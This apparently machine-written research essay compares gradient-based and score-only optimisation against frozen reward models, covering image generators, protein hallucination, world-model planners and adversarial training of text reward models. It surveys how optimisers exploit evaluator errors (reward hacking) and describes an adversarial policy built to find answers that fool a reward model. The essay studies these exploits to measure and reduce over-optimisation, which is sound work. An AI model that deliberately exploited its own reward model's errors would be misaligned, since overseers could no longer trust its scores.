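The ripple is steep, but a batch of samples still estimates its slopes fairly well. With steeper rewards, the estimate can fail, and gradients can then be worse than useless. Robotics researchers know this problem from physics simulators, where a collision can change the outcome abruptly. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compared the two estimates on the same noisy objective, so that the noise itself gave neither an advantage.

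Their simplest case is a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. As with the giraffe counter, the pathwise estimate is always zero, while the score-function estimate still works. Because the pathwise estimate never varies, it also looks perfectly reliable.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimate correct on average, but this may not help in practice. Suppose the slope is 1,000 for one sample in a thousand and zero for the rest. The average slope is 1, but about 90% of batches of 100 samples will contain only zeros, so the estimated slope will be zero. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". Neural reward models have no true jumps, but they could have ramps like this. An exploit at the top of one would be easier to find with scores than with gradients.

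Long chains of calculations can also make pathwise estimates vary wildly, even when the average outcome changes smoothly. This happens in chaotic systems such as a double pendulum, where a small change at the start has a huge effect later. DRaFT's gradient explodes over 50 sampling steps for a similar reason. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the score-function estimate by a quantity that grows with the number of dimensions times the number of steps, but not with the steepness of the system. In their pushing task, where one block pushes another through a spring-like contact, the pathwise estimate did better with a soft spring and the score-function estimate did better with one 100 times stiffer.

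The two kinds of training can also reach different solutions. In one task, the goal was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. The gradient learner got stuck in a flat region, while the score-only learner found the best throw. In another, the goal was to hit a pivoting bar with a ball and transfer as much momentum as possible. The gradient learner aimed closer and closer to the bar's edge until the ball missed, and it couldn't recover. So the claim that both methods pursue the same errors holds only if the reward is smooth enough for the samples to represent its slopes.

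It is unclear how often this matters. Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that gradients fail near jumps. They then tested three standard robot-control tasks, making the simulated contacts in two of them 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. A method that weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance did well on all three without checking for jumps. They conclude that ordinary variance was the main obstacle in these tasks. For the ripple with noise of 0.05 and independent samples for each estimate, this weighting would give the pathwise estimate one-sixth of the weight in one dimension and more than 99.9% in 16,384 dimensions.

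### When every sample scores the same

A policy-gradient method learns from differences between the scores of its samples. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study what happens to language models when these differences are small. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for a prompt. (This is not the variance of the gradient estimates discussed above.) They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

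V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

The theorem assumes that the policy chooses each token with a softmax, the standard way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities. It also assumes bounded scores, infinitesimally small training steps and exact gradients of the average score. Because the gradients are exact, sampling noise doesn't cause the delay, so drawing more samples wouldn't remove it. With a softmax, training shifts probability towards an output in proportion to how likely the output already is and how far its score exceeds the average. If all the likely outputs score about the same, the probabilities barely change.

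The minimum time applies to any measure of quality, including the true one. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the policy's outputs therefore delays real improvement as well as exploitation. If a score-only run shows no exploits after a week, the policy may not have learned much.

The result doesn't apply directly to image generators. In the straight-slope example, cutting s to a thousandth of its value cuts the variance of the scores by a factor of a million, but the gradient with respect to m is still exactly 1. The stall comes from the softmax, and a policy that adds normal noise to a movable centre has no softmax.

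In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a reward model that is wrong only about outputs the starting policy almost never produces. They compare training on the flawed reward with training on the true one, again with exact gradients and tiny steps, for a simplified softmax policy with a single prompt. If the affected outputs are rare enough at the start, the two policies stay close for a limited time.

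This protection weakens quickly because the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, feature vectors have length at most 1, and the two policies must differ by at most 0.01 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs). The affected outputs may then have a combined starting probability of at most about 1 in 2 million for one unit of training time, and about 1 in 50 billion for two. The proof needs these limits, but they don't predict when an exploit will appear, which could be much later.

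Shang and colleagues also prove that such a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that was initially more likely than the best one. This is a bit like getting stuck on the ripple, but it can happen without a gradient of the reward model or any error in the reward.

Rarity also matters for continuous outputs. Suppose the noise in the straight-slope example has a different size sᵢ in each direction. The variance of the score-function estimate for a direction is then roughly the total variance of the scores divided by sᵢ². If the samples vary 100 times less in one direction than in the others, a score-only learner needs about 10,000 times as many samples to measure the slope there equally well. An exploit in that direction is still part of the objective, but the learner is unlikely to find it in any reasonable time. The pathwise estimate doesn't have this problem,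 because the reward model's gradient includes the slope in every direction, even those in which the policy's outputs have hardly varied.

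## What happened when both methods were used on image generators?

In experiments on image generators, reward-gradient methods usually raise the reward model's score much faster than policy-gradient methods, which supports part of the theory. It is harder to tell whether reward-gradient methods also find exploits at a lower score, because most researchers compared finished models that had reached different scores. Each group was also introducing one of the methods it compared, and its own method came out ahead each time.

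### How fast the score rises

The best-known comparison used 45 animal prompts. DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, in a rerun done because Black and colleagues' original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, which would mean it reached that score in fewer than 250 queries, or about 60 updates of four pictures each. Counting the re-noised copies of each picture that DRaFT-LV also scores would raise the number of queries. A whole DRaFT run made 2,000 updates from 8,000 pictures and took about an hour and a half on four TPU chips.

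Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a smaller advantage for a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. AlignProp backpropagates the score through a random number of the last sampling steps, from none to all 50. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with it and ran DDPO's official code on the same four GPUs with the same batch size. AlignProp needed 25 times less data. With HPSv2 as the reward model, it reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

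A score of 2.8 is a low threshold, though. The generator already scored 2.74 on the training prompts before training, so these times are for a gain of about 0.06 points. After 100 epochs, DDPO had reached 2.87 and AlignProp 3.30. If Prabhudesai and colleagues had set the threshold at 3.0, DDPO would not have reached it and there would be no ratio to report. AlignProp also scored higher on the animal prompts, reaching 8.94 from a starting score of 5.73, while DDPO reached 7.18.

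The advantage is much smaller in the largest comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts, using 128 GPUs and ImageReward as the reward model. DRaFT took 8.4 hours, and their own policy-gradient method took 12.1. Judging by the batch sizes, DRaFT generated about 1.5 million images, at 384 per step, and the policy-gradient method generated about 2 million, at 2,048 per step.

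| Comparison | Prompts | Data needed, gradient against score-only | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 45 animals | Under 250 queries against 50,000, to reach 7.4 | – |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 50 animals; HPSv2 prompts | 25 times less | 48 minutes against 23 hours, to reach 2.8 on HPSv2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 million user prompts | About 1.5 million pictures against 2 million, to converge | 8.4 hours against 12.1 |

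Several things could explain why the speed-up shrank from a factor of 200 to 1.3. With 1.5 million prompts instead of 45, both methods have to average over much more variation between prompts, which a reward gradient doesn't remove. DRaFT also made far more pictures per update than Clark and colleagues thought it needed. Their own large runs used 16 per update, or 160,000 in total, and extra pictures add little once the gradient estimate is accurate. Zhang and colleagues probably also tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. Gradients were faster in all three experiments, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the experiment.

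### How the gradient runs went wrong

Clark and colleagues tried to stop DRaFT from collapsing to a single high-scoring animal picture by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but it collapsed even when they switched off 95% of the predictor. Rewarding differences between the pictures in a batch made them more varied, but it also lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

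When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 steps every time, the generator collapsed within two epochs, producing the same picture for every prompt. They avoided this by choosing the number of steps at random. Both versions use the reward model's gradient, so gradient access alone doesn't determine how soon a generator collapses.

The length of the chain isn't a simple explanation either. Clark and colleagues got higher HPSv2 scores by differentiating through one step than through all 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, but got a lower score with one step than with ten, and the highest with a random number of steps. Implementation details evidently matter a lot, so it's risky to treat any one run as representative of gradient methods.

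Another of Clark and colleagues' experiments gives a rough idea of how much of DRaFT's gain would show up under a different reward model. When they trained a generator on PickScore, another model of human preference, its HPSv2 score rose only a fifth to a quarter as much as when they trained on HPSv2 directly. Exploitation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two reward models learned from different people's choices between different pictures. Some of the gain that did show up could also be exploitation, since both reward models started from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, and may share errors.

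After DRaFT training on preference models, the generator also sometimes produced highly detailed pictures even when the prompt was for a simple drawing. People may generally prefer detail, so the reward model was right to favor it on average, but it gave too little weight to the prompt.

### Do gradients cause more exploitation?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient methods are more prone to exploitation, mainly because of their results with ReFL. ReFL raised the ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, far above the 0.85 that their own method reached. But its pictures contained excessive detail and high-frequency noise, and it came fourth of five methods in the ranking by human preference, while their own method came first. They also cite DRaFT's collapse on the aesthetic score as evidence.

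ReFL and the policy-gradient method were not compared at equal scores. Each was trained until its score stopped rising, which happened at 1.29 for ReFL and 0.85 for the policy-gradient method. ReFL's pictures from when it passed 0.85 would have made a fairer comparison. The policy-gradient method might have produced the same noise as ReFL if it had reached 1.29.

DRaFT offers a better test because its final score of 0.82 was almost level with the policy-gradient method's, though it still ranked lower, in third place. On the aesthetic predictor, which Zhang and colleagues used as a second measure, DRaFT's pictures averaged 5.65, compared with 5.78 for the original generator's and 5.92 for the policy-gradient method's. At face value, DRaFT had started to exploit ImageReward at a score where the policy-gradient method had not.

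But gradient access was not the only difference between the two runs. Zhang and colleagues' method also trained on ordinary captioned images, to discourage over-optimization, and DRaFT did not. When they left these images out, their own method produced grain and less realistic pictures too. (Their example is a portrait of the kind they used to test skin-tone diversity, so the reward in that run may not have been ImageReward.)

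The captioned images also make the aesthetic predictor a poor way to compare these methods. Zhang and colleagues chose only images that scored above 6 on an aesthetic predictor. Their method therefore trained on pictures that such a predictor rates highly, which could explain much of its lead over DRaFT. ReFL trained on the same images, and its pictures scored 5.85, higher than the original generator's, despite the visible noise. The human ranking doesn't have this problem, but it still reflects the effect of the extra images on picture quality.

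The methods also differed in which sampling steps they trained on. The DRaFT version in this comparison differentiated only the last step, and ReFL used one of the last ten. The policy-gradient method picked five of the 50 steps at random for each round of updates. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained weights for part of sampling, they found that early steps mostly affect a picture's content and late steps its fine detail. So the noise in ReFL's pictures may come from training on late steps rather than from using gradients.

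The remaining methods in the ranking don't fit the hypothesis neatly. RAFT, which retrains the generator on its own best-scoring pictures and never uses a reward gradient, diverged and came last. The second-place method weights pictures by their scores but takes them all from the original generator, which limits how far the trained generator can drift. The two gradient methods ranked between these.

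With HPSv2 as the reward model, human raters in the AlignProp experiments preferred the gradient method's pictures to DDPO's for quality in 82% of comparisons and for matching the prompt in 64%. They also preferred AlignProp to ReFL and to the original generator.

These comparisons were also made at unequal scores. DDPO had gained only 0.13 points on HPSv2, against AlignProp's 0.56, so raters were mostly comparing a heavily trained generator with a lightly trained one. The result still shows that a gradient method can go well beyond DDPO's final score and make pictures that people prefer to the original generator's. Their ratings may have peaked earlier and then started to fall, but they were still above the starting level.

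### The same access with different reward models

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) attributes exploitation to the use of a single score rather than to gradients. A typical reward model gives a whole video one number, which doesn't show where the video fails to match the prompt. The gradient of that number assigns a value to every pixel, but when the researchers mapped the gradient of VideoAlign, a reward model for video, it was diffuse and often strongest in the wrong places.

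Their method keeps the gradient and changes the reward. It trains a video generator, Wan2.1, against a frozen vision-language model, which is a network that can answer questions about images and videos. Training has four stages:

1. A language model splits the prompt into parts and writes yes-or-no questions about them. Some ask whether the video matches the prompt, and others ask about physical plausibility or picture quality.

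2. The vision-language model prepares a reference answer to each question, with a short explanation. For physics and picture quality, it bases the answer on a real video with the same caption.

3. The generator makes a video, and the frozen model calculates how probable each word of the reference answers is, given that video.

4. Backpropagation through the frozen model, the decoder and the last few sampling steps shows how to make those answers more probable.

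Black and colleagues' captioning reward had no derivative because the model generated its own words. Here the words stay fixed during training and their probabilities vary smoothly with the video, so the reward has a derivative.

The researchers compared this reward with three others, training the generator with reward gradients each time. They judged the results with VBench-2.0, which tests qualities such as creativity and physical realism. With PickScore, the score fell early and dropped far below the original generator's. With VideoAlign, it rose for a while and then declined. A simpler version of their own method, based only on whether the video matched the prompt, was also unstable. The full version stayed above the original generator for longer, but it too collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

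| Reward model | Best VBench-2.0 rating | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| Vision-language model, full set of questions | 55.38 | 64.4 |

These runs all had gradient access, yet exploitation began almost immediately in some and only after thousands of steps in others. The choice of reward model clearly has a large effect, perhaps larger than the choice between gradients and scores. The reward model's breadth seems to be part of the explanation. When the researchers used any one of the three groups of questions alone, the rating fell below the original generator's.

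Most of this evidence comes from learned judges. Sixteen people also compared videos from the original generator and the one trained with the full method on how well they matched the prompts. They preferred the trained generator in 29% of cases, the original in 17%, and neither in the rest. These results support a real but modest improvement, but they don't show how people would rank the other reward models.

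*Diffusion-DRF* also includes Flow-GRPO, which uses only scores. Flow-GRPO's best rating was 50.64, lower than the ratings of the original generator and two of the three gradient runs in the table. This is weak evidence about gradient access because the paper compares complete training methods rather than isolating the effect of the gradient.

### Exploits without gradients

Hong and colleagues show that a generator can develop many exploits without any reward gradient. They applied reinforcement learning to Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. Separate runs used four different rewards: HPS, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Every run produced images with structural defects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human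 body merged with a bear's head.

Each run tended to improve the measures closest to its own reward and worsen others. Training on HPS raised both the HPS and aesthetic scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or the matching model had the opposite effect. The HPS run deteriorated fastest. Hong and colleagues plot only its first 1,200 steps out of about 3,000, because its ratings collapsed soon afterwards. Adding the detector made training more stable, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

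Whether this lowers overall quality depends on the size of the generator. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism of pictures on the WISE benchmark. Training on HPS raised the rating from 0.36 to 0.45 for the Janus-Pro model with about 1 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller generator started out worse, so it probably had more room for real improvement, which outweighed the new defects.

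Some of the defects may not raise the reward at all. In the test with 202 pairs of clean and defective images, the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the matching model did so in 149. When the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. A duplicated limb therefore rarely raises these scores, and may be an unpenalised side effect of other changes. Gradient access alone wouldn't make such a defect appear sooner, because the score doesn't rise as the defect develops.

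HPS is different because it scored the defective image higher almost half the time. A policy trained on HPS could raise its reward by producing at least some defects, and either kind of training could reinforce them.

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a generator to draw a given number of animals, with a vision-language model in the reward. Instead of drawing the right number of animals, the generator wrote a garbled version of the number into the picture, and the vision-language model accepted it. This exploit did not depend on fine detail, and it arose under a reward that had no derivative.

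### Do the two routes find different exploits?

The clearest overlap involves HPSv2, the version of HPS that Hong and colleagues used. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on it with gradients, and the pictures became more colourful and less photorealistic. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro using only HPSv2's scores, its pictures also became more vivid, as well as oversaturated and unrealistic. The generators, prompts and training methods were all different, so the exaggerated colour most likely reflects an error in HPSv2 that either method can exploit.

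Fine detail appeared with both methods too. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures that JPEG compresses badly. With too much training, the pictures filled with high-frequency texture and lost much of their content, and an octopus grew extra arms. Black and colleagues used DDPO for a similar goal, and their pictures eventually turned into noise.

| Exploit | With reward gradients | With scores only |
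|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated colour | DRaFT on HPSv2 | Janus-Pro on HPS |
| Grain and excess detail | ReFL and DRaFT on ImageReward | Zhang and colleagues' own method, without captioned images |
| Loss of variety | DRaFT on the aesthetic score; AlignProp through all 50 steps | Less varied skin tones after training on ImageReward |
| Wrong or distorted body parts | DRaFT on JPEG incompressibility | Janus-Pro on every reward tested |
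| Writing in place of content | – | DDPO with a vision-language model |

The two methods' results match least well on loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the skin tones of generated people were from an even split. Training on ImageReward with their policy-gradient method raised this distance from 0.57 to 0.66. This loss of variety is mild compared with drawing the same picture for every prompt. Gradient methods may be more prone to complete collapse, or they may have been trained further.

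The grain in score-only runs is consistent with the argument that exploits made of fine detail are hard to find without gradients, because grain isn't a precise pattern. If a reward model overrates detail, almost any extra texture will raise the score, and many of the random samples will therefore point in roughly the right direction. The sampler could also supply the texture itself. If some of the noise that Flow-GRPO adds for exploration survives in the finished picture, and the reward model scores it as detail, training will favour pictures that keep more of it.

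A score-only learner would struggle to find an exploit that requires thousands of pixels to change in one specific way. None of these experiments clearly produced such an exploit, even when they used gradients. Clark and colleagues came closest when they trained Stable Diffusion to draw animals that an image classifier would label as something else. With "mouse" as the prompt and "cat" as the target, the generator kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures. A person can see this change, unlike the tiny pixel changes in a standard adversarial attack.

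That may be because the generator has trouble producing arbitrary pixel patterns. Training changed only small matrices added to the network, and these had to work for many different starting noises. If that is the reason, the generator blocks the exploits that gradients should help most to find, leaving broad tendencies that both methods can find. Or perhaps nobody looked closely enough for faint patterns, since most of the evidence is example pictures and scores from other reward models.

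### Four measures of speed

Gradient methods reach a given score with fewer reward queries, and they probably reach exploits with fewer too. DRaFT collapsed within a run of about 8,000 images, while DDPO needed 50,000 queries to reach a score of 7.4. But the researchers measured how many queries it took to reach a score, not how many it took before people's ratings started to fall, so the 200-fold figure applies only to reaching a score.

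The advantage in computation is smaller and less certain. The time ratios range from about 1.4 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment to nearly 30 in the AlignProp experiment. A slower method can also run longer without making progress. If a developer stops both runs after a day, the score-only run may have fewer exploits simply because its score has hardly risen.

These comparisons report scores, times and pictures, but not the KL divergence from the starting model at which each method's quality began to fall. Most of the gradient runs also used LoRA, which makes distances harder to compare because it limits how the generator can change.

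The results conflict on how far the score rises before quality falls, which is the measure that matters most for the dispute. Zhang and colleagues' DRaFT run suggests that gradient methods lose quality at a lower score, but the captioned images and the truncation could explain that. AlignProp went far beyond DDPO's final score, and people still liked its pictures. Neither experiment compared two methods at the same score that differed only in gradient access.

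Even a matched comparison might not isolate the effect of gradient access. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and evaluated it with PickScore. To reduce exploitation of HPSv2, they tried stopping training early, adding a KL penalty, and scaling down the trained weights after full training. Scaling down the weights worked best. So generators that start from the same model and use the same reward gradient can have similar HPSv2 scores but different scores on a second reward model. If a policy-gradient run scored higher on the second model at an equal HPSv2 score, the difference in gradient access would be only one possible reason.

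## Does the same pattern appear in proteins, control and text?

Many of the image experiments used other reward models as judges, and these can share the errors they are meant to detect. Protein designers can make a protein in the laboratory and see whether it folds, and robotics researchers can run a plan in a simulator. Both groups also optimize against frozen networks, with or without gradients.

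### Protein designs that fail in the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order and estimates how accurate its prediction is. Designers also use it in reverse, in a method called hallucination, to search for a sequence that AlphaFold2 confidently predicts will fold into a suitable shape. AlphaFold2's confidence serves as the reward model's score, and laboratory tests serve as the held-out judge.

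In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) searched by mutation alone for single chains and symmetric groups of up to seven identical chains. They started from a random sequence, made random changes, and used AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure to decide which changes to keep. The search typically settled on a structure within a few hundred steps. They then tried to produce 150 high-confidence designs in bacteria, but almost none were soluble in useful amounts. None of the few that were marginally soluble had both the right number of chains and the predicted kind of structure.

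A search without gradients can produce false designs with few reward queries. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single mutations, and a few hundred steps are too few to try each one. Perhaps false designs are common among the sequences that AlphaFold2 rates highly, in which case almost any search would find them.

AlphaFold2 predicts shape, not solubility, so insolubility alone wouldn't prove it wrong. But when Wicky and colleagues gave the sequences to a second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, it made no confident prediction for most of them. The researchers suspect that the search had over-fitted to AlphaFold2.

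The shapes themselves were mostly fine. ProteinMPNN is a network that proposes a sequence to fit the path of a protein's backbone. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022, *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*) kept a subset of the failed backbones, discarded the sequences and used the network to generate new ones. The median yield of soluble protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. Of 96 new designs, Dauparas and colleagues counted 73 as soluble, while Wicky and colleagues counted 71. Fifty had about the right size. AlphaFold2 still helped to choose the new sequences, but choosing among a few dozen candidates exploits its errors much less than hundreds of successive optimisation steps do.

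Redesign can't help if the predicted shape is also wrong. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes using a genetic algorithm, another method that uses only scores, to search for proteins that coil like a spring. One type, the β-solenoids, failed in the laboratory even though AlphaFold2 had predicted them with high confidence. The proposed explanation is that AlphaFold2 tends to predict this shape for repetitive sequences, whether or not it is physically stable. The search often converged on β-solenoids within as few as five generations, much faster than on the other types, so an error this broad is easy to find by trial and error.

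The choice of predictor also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, Anishchenko and colleagues searched by mutation against a different network, trRosetta. According to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, 62 of the 129 designs were soluble and showed the predicted structure. These results were very different from those of the AlphaFold2 search, although neither search used gradients. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the AlphaFold2 designs had to assemble from several chains.

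Designers can also backpropagate through AlphaFold2. *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues* describes a procedure in which the sequence enters the network as a table with a column for each position and a row for each of the 20 amino acids. Backpropagation gives a derivative for every entry. The method uses these derivatives to update a table of preferences, puts the most preferred amino acid at each position and runs the network again.

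It isn't clear that gradients make this search much faster. *Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes* used 600 steps of gradient descent through RoseTTAFold, more than the mutation searches typically needed. But its designs also had to hold a fragment of a malaria protein in a fixed shape, and they may not have needed all 600 steps.

Success in the laboratory is even harder to compare, because designers now usually redesign the sequence after the search. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* describes a typical workflow: one method generates a backbone, a network such as ProteinMPNN supplies a new sequence, and a structure predictor checks the result. A high final success rate is therefore weak evidence about the sequences that a gradient search originally found, which may have had similar problems. *AlphaDesign*, which presents an evolutionary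 design method, cites both the mutation designs and a gradient-based method by Frank and colleagues as examples of difficulties with solubility and expression, but this doesn't show which kind of search fails more often.

Score-only methods can find exploits for both proteins and images, and the choice of evaluator makes a large difference in both cases. But the image generators mostly drifted towards broad, visible faults such as exaggerated colour, while many of the false proteins had a plausible shape and were wrong only in their sequence. This may be because a mutation search sets each amino acid directly, whereas training an image generator changes its images only through its parameters.

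### Plans that work only in the model

A world model is a network that predicts how an action will change a scene. A planner uses it to search for a series of actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal image. The score is the predicted distance to the goal, so lower is better, and a simulator can show what the actions really do. The search adjusts the actions directly, so there is no policy to train.

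The most common score-only planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the best 30 and centres the next draws on their average. It does this 30 times, which takes 9,000 predictions. A gradient planner backpropagates the distance through the world model to the actions. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran it for 100 steps.

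The gradient planner and CEM both used the same frozen world model, DINO-WM, to plan in PointMaze, a task in which a ball has to roll through a maze. The gradient planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the actual distance in the simulator. CEM reduced both, and the two distances stayed almost equal.

This comparison is closer to a fair test than anything in the image experiments, and it supports the view that gradients speed up exploitation. The gradient planner went wrong after about 1% as many predictions as CEM used. It also made no real progress before going wrong, as expected if it finds different errors, not just the same ones sooner.

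But the planners differ in more than their access to gradients. At each iteration, CEM scores random action sequences and moves to the average of the best, so narrow errors in the world model partly cancel out. The gradient planner adds no noise after its random start. In the ripple example, that difference was enough to change which errors a search finds. In the tests of task success, Agrawal and colleagues also had the gradient planner minimise the distance to the goal along the whole path, not just at the end.

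CEM also shows a clear onset of exploitation, although it uses no gradients. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM on DINO-WM and executed its plan after every round. In the Wall task, which requires moving through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds (3,300 predictions), then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance kept falling. MPPI, another planner that uses only scores, did worse. Its final plan failed on 68% of the Wall problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

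The cause on Wall was a systematic error. Some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the planners exploited the resulting mistakes. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped only partly. The predicted distance was about as low for the bad plans as for the good ones, so it didn't help identify the bad ones.

Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of gradients depends on the task:

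| Task, with DINO-WM | Success with gradients (Agrawal and colleagues) | Success with CEM (Agrawal and colleagues) | Problems that CEM solved and then lost (Tian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 92% | 0 of 50 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 76% | 92% | 0 of 46 |
| Wall | 80% | 82% | 64 of 122 |

The gradient planner did clearly worse than CEM on the two tasks where CEM didn't exploit the model, and about as well on the one where CEM did. Plausibly, both planners find broad errors like the one on Wall, while finer errors mislead only the gradient planner. Three tasks are too few to be confident about this, and the success rates come from only 50 problems per task. Agrawal and colleagues also let the planners replan after each action, which corrects some mistakes, whereas Tian and colleagues executed each plan to the end.

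Attempts to repair the world model support the same conclusion. Agrawal and colleagues first retrained it on the gradient planner's own plans, with the outcomes corrected by the simulator. This should have worked if the problem was that the planner strayed into unfamiliar situations, but the gap didn't shrink and success improved only on PointMaze. They then trained the world model on inputs with small changes chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. This smoothed the score as a function of the actions and narrowed the gap. The gradient planner's success rose to 98% on PointMaze, 92% on PushT and 96% on Wall, equal to or better than CEM's on the original model. So the harm came from following the many small false slopes in the score, rather than from gradient access itself.

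Weak search may also partly explain CEM's resistance. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 PushT problems that CEM had failed to solve and for which they knew a working plan. In 17 of them, the world model gave the working plan a better score than all 900 of CEM's recorded candidates. CEM failed on those 17 because it never tried a plan that good. A planner that can't find the best-scoring working plans may also miss many plans that score well but don't work.

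On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the failures were of the opposite kind. The known working plan never scored better than CEM's candidates. The distance to the goal was a good guide to success if Jia and colleagues calculated it from the real outcome, but little better than chance if they calculated it from the prediction. A larger search then mostly finds plans that the world model overrates. If N candidates are about equally good in reality, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best-scoring one looks better than it is by about

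σ√(2 log N).

For CEM's 9,000 predictions this is 4.3σ, and with four times as many it is only 4.6σ. The formula is only a rough guide, because CEM bases each round of draws on what scored well in the last. But it suggests that the evaluator's accuracy matters more than the size of the search. Consistent with this, just running the PushT world models at lower numerical precision turned most of CEM's failures there into cases of overrated plans.

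Theory predicts that gradients help more as the output gets larger, and plans are small. A 40-step plan in PushT has 80 numbers, while an image latent has 16,384. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues found that CEM reached the goal more often than plain gradient descent for 40-step plans (61% to 51%) but less often for 60-step plans (7% to 16%). They measured success inside the world model, so these figures show which planner is better at improving the score, not which makes better plans.

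The same experiments give the best evidence so far that control of the input matters separately from gradient access. Some planners optimise the intermediate states as well as the actions. Psenka and colleagues found that such a planner can change almost any state very slightly so that the world model predicts reaching the goal in one step with no action. This exploit resembles a standard adversarial attack on an image classifier. Gradients with respect to the actions worked much better, even though they pass through the same network. When Psenka and colleagues blocked only the gradients with respect to the states in their own planner, its success on 40-step plans rose from 47% to 59%.

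An image generator is more like a planner that can only choose actions, and that restriction may protect it from such exploits more than a lack of gradients would.

### Text, where the gradient stops at the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random using those probabilities. The reward model then scores the finished answer.

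The random draw blocks ordinary backpropagation. Suppose the policy chooses "good" with probability 0.6 and "bad" otherwise, and the reward model gives them 2 points and 1 point. The average score is 1.6, and raising the probability of "good" to 0.61 would raise it to 1.61. But a computer makes the choice by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and writing "good" if the number is below the probability of "good". If the number is 0.3, the policy writes "good" both before and after the change, and the score stays at 2. The derivative along this path is zero, as it is for almost every draw, even though the change raises the average score. The giraffe counter has the same problem, except that its jump is in the reward rather than the output. Policy-gradient methods work in both cases.

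A developer who has the reward model's parameters can still compute a gradient with respect to its input. The reward model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and backpropagation gives the derivative of the score with respect to those numbers. But following that derivative usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token. The policy could instead give the reward model a blend of embeddings, such as 60% of the one for "good" and 40% of the one for "bad". That makes the whole chain from policy to score differentiable, but the reward model was not trained on blends, and a blend with a high score may not correspond to any text with a high score.

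Protein designers face the same difficulty with amino acids, and they get around it by using the gradient only to guide which real sequence to try next. But they have 20 options per position, while a language model has tens of thousands and generates each token from the ones before it. Most language-model training therefore relies on scores alone, and text offers no good pair of runs to compare. Text can still show how much a search for errors can find using only scores.

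Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to do exactly that. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. R₁ is the one under attack and R₂ is a second opinion. If an answer y to a prompt x gets a higher score from R₁ than the starting model's answers do on average, the policy receives

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where λ is around 10. Otherwise it receives a lower reward that rises with R₁. The policy therefore looks for answers that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates as badly as possible. It learns by a standard policy-gradient method.

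Four human annotators then compared the adversarial answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as a success if R₁ preferred the adversarial answer and the annotators preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy in the usual way on R₁ alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model under attack | Success of Adv-RM | Success of ordinary over-training |
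|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

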